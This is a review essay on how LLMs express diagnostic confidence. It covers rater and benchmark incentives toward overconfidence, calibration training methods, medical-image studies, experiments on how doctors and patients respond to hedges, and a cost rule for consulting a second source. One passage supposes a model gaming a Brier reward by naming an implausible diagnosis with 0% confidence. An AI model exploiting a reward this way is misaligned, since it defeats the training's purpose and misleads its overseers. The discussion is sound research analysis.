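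Overconfidence seems to arise mostly after the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this stage leaves a model fairly well calibrated, at least against its training text, but still prone to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a date. The model may likewise invent details about a syndrome that appears in a single case report. Later stages of training affect whether it hedges such an answer or states it flatly.

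### Raters who reject hedged answers

In preference training, the LLM learns to write replies that score highly with the reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between replies. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced how this training affected hedges in models from 2023 and earlier.

In four public collections of such choices, expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to ones with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain".

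Rejecting hedged answers could sometimes be good judgement. When the same team tested nine chatbots, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject hedged answers more often. But the reward model's scores changed with the wording even when there was no answer to judge. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, with replies such as "I think it's" that named no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

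That gap is far bigger than the raters' own preference. Reward models usually turn a difference in scores, d, into the probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring reply:

P(chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If this reward model also scores replies on a log-odds scale, the difference of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings means that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The reward model was trained on whole replies rather than fragments like these, so it may exaggerate raters' preference less than this figure suggests. Training the LLM to produce whatever scores highest can then add to the exaggeration, and a mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in the model.

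The finished models fit this account. OpenAI's GPT-3 used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, both as a raw text predictor and after training on example replies. The version with preference training used more expressions of certainty, and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 showed the same shift compared with its raw predictor. These models are old, and developers may have since changed their instructions to raters. GPT-5's underconfidence on some medical questions suggests that the bias isn't inevitable.

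### Marking that rewards a guess

The other cause is the way developers score tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the model's best answer for the man with chest pain, pulmonary embolism, has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even if the chance were only 10%, the guess would earn 0.1 on average. So if two models know the same things, one that always guesses will score higher than one that sometimes says "I don't know", and a developer who picks versions by their scores will keep the one that guesses.

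Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same research by one of its authors, proposes taking points away for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points and the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With k = 1, the 60% answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should still give it. With k = 3, it earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model does better to say "I don't know" unless its chance of being right is above 75%.

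Kalai and colleagues want this sort of change in the main benchmarks. They think adding a few separate tests for invented answers would achieve little while all the others still reward guessing. That seems right about the incentive, but Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical", and it doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from marking. The work also explains models' failure to abstain better than it explains their wrong percentages. An exam that marks only the answer gives the same 0.6 points on average whether the model states 60% or 99%, so it doesn't reward one figure over the other.

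### A reward for stating the true probability

To train the percentage itself, a developer has to mark it. A proper scoring rule is a way of marking probabilities that gives the best average result for stating the true one. The Brier score is an example. As a reward, with c for the stated confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

R = 1 − (c − y)²

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is

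E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the model states. It is zero when c equals p, and any other number lowers the reward. Here are the average rewards for the 60% answer:

| Stated confidence | Exam mark | Brier reward | Reward of 1 minus the plain distance between c and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
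| 90% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without the squaring, the reward would be highest for stating 100%, as in the last column, and would train a model to be overconfident.

A model that also chooses the answer can exploit the Brier reward. It could name a disease that the patient plainly doesn't have, state 0% confidence and collect the full reward every time. Adding a point for a correct diagnosis removes this incentive. If the model states the true probability p that its diagnosis is correct, its average reward is then 1 + p², which is highest for the most probable diagnosis. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) is one of several papers that use the Brier score in training, and others use a logarithmic score.

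The reward depends on discrimination as well as calibration. A model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones receives a higher reward than one that gives its average accuracy as its confidence every time. But a scoring rule cannot supply information that the model lacks, so the result depends on how well the model can detect its own errors.

### Metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues added a second judgement to the reward. They mainly aimed to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence, which they estimated from how well its repeated answers agree. The earlier tests of words like "likely" found that hedges often fail to match this internal confidence.

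In each round of training, the model writes several replies to one question, stating its confidence after every sentence. Software scores each reply mainly on whether those confidence levels match the agreement among the samples. The score also depends on whether the answer is right, the confidence fits the accuracy, and the format is correct. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

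The new part is a question to the model about its own performance: what share of the confidences in this reply are close to the measured ones? The software compares the predicted share with the actual one:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a reply has four sentences and three of the confidences are close, the actual share of close confidences is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 gives Z = 1, and one of 0.25 gives Z = 0.75. For replies whose confidences match better than the group's average, the software multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, which doubles it when the prediction is exact.

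The team trained four small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 trivia questions each. They tested them on ten sets of questions, including trivia, science exams and maths. Here are the averages for the two 8-billion-parameter models. The last column is the Brier score that a model would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy:

| Model and training | Match with repeated answers (1 is perfect) | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence | Brier score of a constant |
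|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The paper highlights a gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure is for Qwen3, where ordinary reinforcement learning had made the match slightly worse than no training. For Llama, the gain was 9%.

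For a doctor, the Brier scores matter more. With Qwen3, the new method improved both the match with repeated answers and the fit between internal confidence and accuracy. With Llama, that fit was worse than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and slightly worse than with a constant 41%. Llama's stated confidence therefore came to match an internal confidence that was a poor guide to the truth. If the man has a torn aorta and the model answers "pulmonary embolism" every time, the main part of this reward favours stating a confidence near 100%.

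The team also had another LLM turn the numbers into hedges, using a list of suitable phrases for each level of confidence. The two 8-billion-parameter models then scored 0.82 and 0.83 for how well their hedges matched their repeated answers. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. So a small model can learn to hedge more consistently than a large one without that training, though GPT-5 and Gemini were still right far more often.

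### Overconfidence about medical images

Models that answer questions about scans have also been overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, from April 2026, tested eight open models on three sets of radiology questions in English, and measured confidence by how much a model's 20 answers to each question agreed. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points in all eight. Larger models were overconfident too. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, but confidence rose just as much, from 86% to 95%.

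Medical training doesn't clearly help or hurt calibration. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 44 points in a model fine-tuned on medical data, compared with 33 and 28 in two general models. The paper suggests that such fine-tuning may damage calibration. But the models also differed in other ways, and another medical model trained by reinforcement learning had an error of only 26 points in the same test.

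The April study, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, also tested a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. Ordinary recalibration fixed most of the calibration error but couldn't change which answers ranked highest, so the study added a second score for how likely an answer is to have no basis in the image. Software calculates this score by comparing ten answers to the original scan with ten answers to a slightly altered copy. A formula fitted on past cases then combines the two scores. This raised the AUROC by 0.05 on average, and by 0.10 for stated percentages on open-ended questions. Fitting the formula took only one or two hundred labelled cases, a number most hospitals could collect.

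*Just how sure are you?*, from June 2026, builds a similar idea into training. Each question appears in four versions, which pair either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. To alter the options, the software shuffles them and replaces the wrong ones with options from other questions of the same type. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its stated confidence.

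Suppose the model is right 8 times in 10 with an X-ray and 3 times in 10 with a black image. Its confidence should fall by 50 percentage points when the black image replaces the X-ray. If it falls only from 90% to 85%, the model's confidence evidently comes from something other than the X-ray, and the training applies a penalty of (0.05 − 0.50)² = 0.20. A Brier term also pulls each confidence towards its target, another term pulls it towards 50% to prevent extreme values, and a third keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

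The researchers behind *Just how sure are you?* trained Google's MedGemma, which has 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 questions from the first of these sets:

| Question set | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 70.5%, 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.63, 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5%, 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.53, 0.64 |
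| MedXpertQA | 23.8%, 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.49, 0.51 |

On new questions from the same source as the training set, the model's stated confidence became very good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The set mixes many kinds of images, so the model may partly have learned which kinds it handles well, though that would also be useful to know.

Calibration on that set got slightly worse, probably because of the pull towards 50%, which had a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the Brier term. With those two terms alone, the best stated confidence is 0.2p + 0.4, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so even an answer that is certain to be right gets only 60%. The comparison between versions spreads the stated confidences out again, but a hospital would still want to recalibrate them.

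On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, calibration error fell by almost three quarters, even though no method beat chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to express doubt about hard questions without learning which of its answers were wrong. On PMC-VQA it did learn something about its errors, though an AUROC of 0.64 is still weak.

### Asking for humility in the prompt

BODHI (Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble, and Inquisitive) tries to get more cautious answers from a model without retraining it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*. It first has the model break down its uncertainty about the case. Rules then set the tone of the reply based on that uncertainty and the case's complexity or seriousness. The project's page, *BODHI Framework*, lists four possible responses: proceed and monitor, stay watchful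 and consider alternatives, ask for clarification, or escalate to a human expert.

*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 hard cases from HealthBench, with five runs for each of two small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 mini included appropriate clarifying questions in 97.3% of its replies, up from 7.8%, and its overall score rose by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-4o mini went from 0% to 73.5%, but its score rose by only 2.2 points.

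These large changes in behaviour show that a prompt can get a model to ask questions. But HealthBench awards points for asking and hedging, so part of any rise in the score may come directly from the behaviours BODHI requires. GPT-4o mini's small gain suggests that asking many more questions doesn't necessarily make a reply much better.

The paper also reports very large effect sizes, such as 11.56 for GPT-4.1 mini's overall score. An effect size is the improvement divided by a standard deviation, here about 1.4 points. Scores for individual cases almost certainly vary by far more than that, so the standard deviation probably measures the spread between repeated runs. If so, the large effect size means that the average improvement is easy to reproduce, but not that it is enormous for each patient.

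HealthBench doesn't measure calibration, so it is unknown whether models using BODHI hedge more when they are wrong. A model that asks a question in 97% of cases also does little to show the doctor which cases lack information. A stricter test would add cases with enough information for a diagnosis, where the model should name the disease instead of asking more questions. Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) that the framework still needs testing in real clinical work.

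### Whether accuracy suffers

Training a model to express confidence better can make its answers less accurate, because the same network produces both. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 on 2,000 randomly chosen questions, its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. Its accuracy was 57% when they instead chose the questions on which the model rated its own hedging best and worst. Llama's accuracy was 41% with either method, so the damage is hard to predict for a new model.

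Training MedGemma without the term that keeps its answers close to the original ones also reduced its accuracy, by 15 points on PMC-VQA and 11 points on MedXpertQA. With the term, accuracy on both sets stayed within a point of where it started. On questions from the same source as the training set, MedGemma lost only 2 points without the term, so testing on that source alone would have hidden most of the loss. A developer who reports better calibration should therefore also report accuracy on questions from other sources.

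### A new hospital, specialty or language

A proper scoring rule gives the highest average reward for stating the probability that holds in the training cases. In the phaeochromocytoma example, training on the exam vignettes with a Brier reward therefore teaches a model to state 60%. In the clinic, where 10% of such patients have the tumour, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.66, while stating 10% would earn 0.91.

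Metacognitive feedback carried over very well between kinds of question. After training on trivia alone, both 8-billion-parameter models scored at least 0.81 on each of the ten test sets. But this kind of transfer is easier, because agreement between repeated answers is a property of the model, whichever hospital uses it, while the accuracy of those answers also depends on the patients.

The medical image results are closer to what a hospital needs because they concern right and wrong answers. The AUROC fell from 0.93 on the familiar source to 0.64 and 0.51 on the others. However, the question sets differed in difficulty, image type and style, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of moving to another hospital or specialty. The best direct evidence on hospitals is still ConfiDx, which caught fewer incomplete notes in Minnesota than at the Boston hospital that supplied its training data.

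Almost no one has tested how language affects a model's stated confidence. One of the radiology sets in the April study has questions in two languages, but the team used only the English ones. Zhou and colleagues also studied only English hedges. They note that people hedge very differently across languages and cultures, so trained phrases may carry over less well than percentages. A hospital could check by giving the model the same confirmed cases in two languages. If accuracy drops from 80% to 65% in the second language, stated confidence should drop by about as much, and wrong answers should still get lower confidence than correct ones.

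## How doctors and patients respond to stated confidence

A stated confidence, however accurate, helps only if it changes what the reader does in the right cases. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism, 55%" and starts the blood thinner she would have started anyway has gained nothing from the number. If the number makes her drop a correct diagnosis, it has made her decision worse.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

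Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Many studies measure trust instead, by asking people how far they trust a system or by counting how often they follow it. An invented example shows why that is a poor measure. Doctors A and B see the same 100 diagnoses from a model, of which 80 are right:

| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
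|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the model | Good: A 80, B 60 | Over-reliance: A 0, B 20 |
| Doctor rejects the model | Under-reliance: A 0, B 20 | Good: A 20, B 0 |

Both doctors follow the model 80 times, so their average trust is the same, but A uses the advice perfectly while B misuses it in 40 cases. A good confidence statement would help B use the advice more as A does, without changing how often B follows it.

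In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) propose stricter definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, based on what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. They count over-reliance only when an acceptable first decision becomes unacceptable because the doctor adopted wrong advice. The over-reliance rate is the share of such cases among all those in which the first decision was acceptable and the advice was wrong. They count under-reliance when a wrong first decision stays wrong although the model offered a correction. If the doctor and the model make the same mistake from the start, the case counts as neither, but they recommend recording it separately because the model may have reinforced the error.

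### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its wording alone. They showed 301 American adults questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

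The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for the two older models and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. Participants, judging from the explanations alone, reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out useful information that the internal confidence contained. Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

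The team then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Readers trusted answers less when the wording was less certain. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. This is a concern in medicine, where models usually reply with several fluent paragraphs.

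The calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed when the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the hedge happened to match, so no participant used a system that hedged reliably throughout. People might learn to use the hedges better if they practiced with a system that did.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even when the model's hedges matched its confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. The doctor with the chest-pain patient is better placed because she can order a scan.

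### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedged answers to medical questions. They gave 404 members of the public eight difficult yes-or-no questions. Most groups also saw replies that were presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but were generated by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the replies were wrong. In two groups, half the replies opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems"). Participants could also look things up.

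| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "it's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, compared with no hedges. General hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, which weakens the evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the exact wording matters.

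A comparison of hedged and plain replies within each group even points the other way:

| Hedge | Right answers when the AI was right (plain, hedged) | Right answers when the AI was wrong (plain, hedged) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" | 92.2%, 89.2% | 43.6%, 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" | 94.8%, 83.1% | 32.8%, 48.0% |

Here "it's not clear" had the larger effect on the reply it was attached to. A possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, including its replies without a hedge. The people who saw "I'm not sure" also reported less desire to use the system afterwards than either of the other AI groups. General wariness helped in this experiment, but a hospital would want a hedge to affect only the answer it is attached to.

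The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were right. Accuracy could still rise because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any push towards doubt could help. In the table, "it's not clear" lowered readers' accuracy by 11.7 points when the reply was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the reply was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a model that is right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower readers' accuracy by about 9 points on the hedged answers. They would raise accuracy only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that an accurate model needs to hedge mostly on its wrong answers.

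Hedges had a far larger effect when people saw little else. In a simulated trivia task, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged replies. A hedge probably has much less effect when a fluent explanation with links follows it.

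### A score instead of a phrase

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar experiment with numbers. In the final sample, 192 American graduates without medical jobs answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw either one score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red tint on each uncertain word.

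The single score, which a hospital would most likely show, did not produce the benefit that Kim and colleagues found. People agreed with the AI 65.7% of the time with the score and 67.4% without it, and their accuracy was 61.7% with it and 65.7% without it. Neither difference was significant. People with the score agreed with fewer of the right replies (77%, against 83%) and slightly more of the wrong ones (55%, against 52%), although these shifts could be chance. They also reported searching the internet more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, which people without the score did not. The score may therefore have helped them choose which replies to check, but not well enough to improve their answers.

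This is not a fair test of a good confidence score, because the single score was the model's own stated uncertainty and the researchers deliberately kept poor scores to reflect current practice. GPT-4o mini was also old by 2026.

More detailed displays of uncertainty had some unwelcome effects. Tinting individual words raised agreement to 73.0%. Of the people who saw a score for each reasoning step, 32% clicked a link to check the reply, compared with 56% of those who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less. People may have treated the detailed display as a substitute for checking.

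### Experiments with clinicians

Doctors know more than these participants, but they are also open to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers planted serious errors in some of its suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

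Randomised trials in which doctors see a confidence signal beside an LLM's diagnosis are only starting to appear. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge against automation bias in a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, using six written cases. A trial registration on Syfrah describes a nudge of this kind, in which doctors first see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and then a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence.

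That design tests several things at once, so a benefit could come from the track record, the colours, or just a reminder to be careful. Adding a group with randomly assigned colours would help separate these explanations, because random colours remind doctors to be careful without indicating which answers to doubt.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a less direct signal of reliability, the sources that a model cites. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered exam-style questions, then saw the answer and citations from an LLM system called CORA and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did with CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it:

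| Physicians' behaviour | No supporting citation | At least one supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Own answer right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Relying on the citations was sensible on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But the citations that helped physicians accept good advice also made them vulnerable to wrong answers that looked well supported. Displayed confidence would probably have the same effects, with wrong answers stated at 95% doing the most harm. Good discrimination therefore matters even more once doctors start to act on the stated confidence.

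The physicians judged the citations themselves, so cause and effect may be partly reversed, since someone already inclined to accept an answer may be quicker to see support for it. The study also had no group that simply took a second look at each question, and a second look alone could account for some of the gain.

The study also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one, which is 35%. As a share of all 736 decisions, the same 17 cases are only 2%. (The other six abandoned answers, by the paper's figures, came when CORA was right, so they were not over-reliance at all.)

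### Time pressure, effort and experience

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to fall on the same side of a clinical threshold as the AI's. These changes corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7% of all assessments under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

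The wish to save effort also affects whether people check AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A busy doctor who sees "60%" beside a diagnosis faces a similar temptation to accept it unchecked if checking means opening three other programs.

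Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A later simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that further training was strongly protective, but it included only 20 radiology residents. Its numbers were estimates of a patient's cancer risk, so it doesn't show how doctors respond to a model's confidence in its answer.

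### Warnings on every answer

Chatbot companies already attach a general warning that the system can make mistakes. Such warnings may help. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which plain-language notices about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But because the same warning appears on every reply, it can't help users tell which answers are wrong.

Putting a warning on every answer also gives readers a reason to ignore the warnings. If a model is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 warnings are attached to correct answers. Suppose the software instead flagged ten of every 100 answers and caught four of the five errors. Then four in ten warnings would be justified, and a doctor who checked the flagged answers would often find a mistake.

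Whether doctors become habituated to confidence statements is still mostly a guess. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues each used only eight questions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 cases in sequence, still far fewer than they would see in months of daily use. A proper test would follow the same doctors for months and check whether low percentages still led them to investigate further.

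People can also misread why a model hedges. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system hedged because it had trouble with the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. A reader who takes a hedge for legal caution has little reason to check the answer.

### What doctors report from practice

All the experiments so far used prepared questions, written cases or images, with no patient waiting. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice about their actual work. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly through free apps on their own devices.

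When the trainees were really unsure, they still preferred to ask experienced colleagues and trainers, whose judgement they generally trusted more. But general practitioners often work alone. "In the hospital you just call the senior physician," one trainee said, explaining why doctors in a practice are more inclined to ask AI. Seven trainees thought this isolation made general practitioners more likely to accept AI's answers uncritically. Doctors therefore tend to use the model in place of a colleague when nobody else is there to notice its mistakes.

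Nine trainees used AI to confirm a view they had already formed, and eleven said it reduced their uncertainty. Nine described a false sense of security, for example because the model's output sounds certain and acknowledges errors only when challenged. Twelve compared the output with guidelines or standard reference works, particularly to settle contradictions. If contradictions prompt these checks, doctors may not check a wrong diagnosis when the model gives the same one.

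How much agreement should reassure a doctor depends on how she asks. Suppose she is right in 80 of 100 cases. If the model sees only the findings, it might agree with 72 of her right diagnoses and 5 of her wrong ones, so 94% of the diagnoses they agree on are right. If she writes "I think this is an embolism, do you agree?", it might agree with 78 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones. Then only 82% are right, barely better than her own record. One trainee raised this risk of leading questions. (Agreement can still be informative when the model knows the doctor's opinion, as it was for the experts assisted by ConfiDx.)

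These are self-reports from volunteers, who may have described themselves too favorably. Fourteen of the 17 stressed that the decision remained theirs, and only three trainees said that AI had strongly influenced them. But the trained physicians in Pakistan were also free to decide, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

Direct measurements from real care are scarce. Barone and colleagues treat most studies of doctors using LLMs as indirect evidence for surgery, because those studies used written cases or simulations. They describe two systems in surgeons' and anaesthetists' everyday workflows, which helped with documentation and with sorting patients for joint care. One processed 6,193 cases, but doctors gave feedback on only 17%. Neither system's evaluation measured over-reliance.

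*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The trial checked physicians' notes for signs that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly tell notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, which the paper calls compelling evidence against direct adoption of the model's assessments. The result is at least encouraging, since it comes from real consultations. But the notes would also look alike if doctors copied assessments that resembled what they would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

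### How patients differ from doctors

None of these experiments gave doctors and patients the same diagnoses with the same confidence statements, so any comparison is indirect. The clearest difference is that a doctor can respond to a low confidence number by examining the patient again, ordering a test or recalling a similar case. One German trainee said that noticing a wrong answer takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly lacked that knowledge, and recognising doubtful answers did not help them find better ones.

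Patients may also feel reassured without learning anything. In a small trial by Barone and colleagues, 57 people with a nose or sinus condition looked up treatments with ChatGPT or Google. Both groups felt less torn about their decision afterwards, with no significant difference between them, but their knowledge of the treatments had not significantly changed.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the man with chest pain asks a chatbot at home and it wrongly suggests a strained muscle, he could rely on it too much and stay away from the hospital, with no doctor to catch the error. Kim and colleagues note that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Fear could make a patient dismiss a harmless diagnosis given with 90% confidence, or hope could make him accept one given with only 60%. Researchers can't tell which is more common from answers to prepared questions.

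## Deciding when to turn to another source

A doctor deciding whether to check a model's diagnosis has to consider how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how hard it would be to check. If the model's stated confidence is 90%, the 10% chance of error may be acceptable for hay fever, but it is far too high if the patient might have a torn aorta. Checking is also easier to justify when it takes a phone call rather than a scan.

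### A rule for consulting

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, and d the chance that a second source catches the error if it is wrong. L is the harm of an uncaught error, and c is the cost of consulting, in the same units as L. If the doctor acts on the answer alone, the expected harm is (1 − p) × L. If she consults, a share 1 − d of the errors still gets through and she pays c every time, so the expected total is (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L + c. Consulting gives the lower total when

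(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a call to the cardiologist costs 1 unit, including the delay, and he catches 60% of errors. An uncaught error is as bad as 50 such calls. Then she should call whenever

p < 1 − c / (d × L) = 1 − 1/30 ≈ 96.7%

The cut-off depends heavily on the other three numbers, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | d | L | c | Consult when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error, phone call | 0.6 | 50 | 1 | 96.7% |
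| Serious error, weaker second source | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 90% |
| Serious error, expensive test | 0.6 | 50 | 6 | 80% |
| Mild error, phone call | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 66.7% |
| Trivial error, phone call | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | Never |

The rule needs the true chance of being right, so a badly calibrated model can lead the doctor to the wrong decision. Suppose the model states 97% for each of 100 patients, just above the cut-off, and she makes no calls. The totals depend on how often the model is actually right:

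| Actual accuracy | Total harm and cost, no calls | Total harm and cost, calling every time |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 150 | 160 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 500 |

If the 97% is accurate, she saves 10 units over 100 patients by not calling the cardiologist. If the model is right only 80% of the time, 20 of those patients have a wrong diagnosis. The cardiologist would have caught 12 of those errors, so her patients lose 500 units when she doesn't call. If the model instead states 80% but is right 97% of the time, she calls about all 100 patients and loses only 10 units. With stakes like these, a hospital should worry much more about overconfidence than underconfidence.

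Small errors in estimating accuracy matter little near the cut-off. If the true accuracy is 96%, a call is worth 1.2 units and costs 1, so skipping it loses only 0.2. This helps because a hospital would need about 1,100 past cases at one confidence level to measure an accuracy of 97% to within a percentage point.

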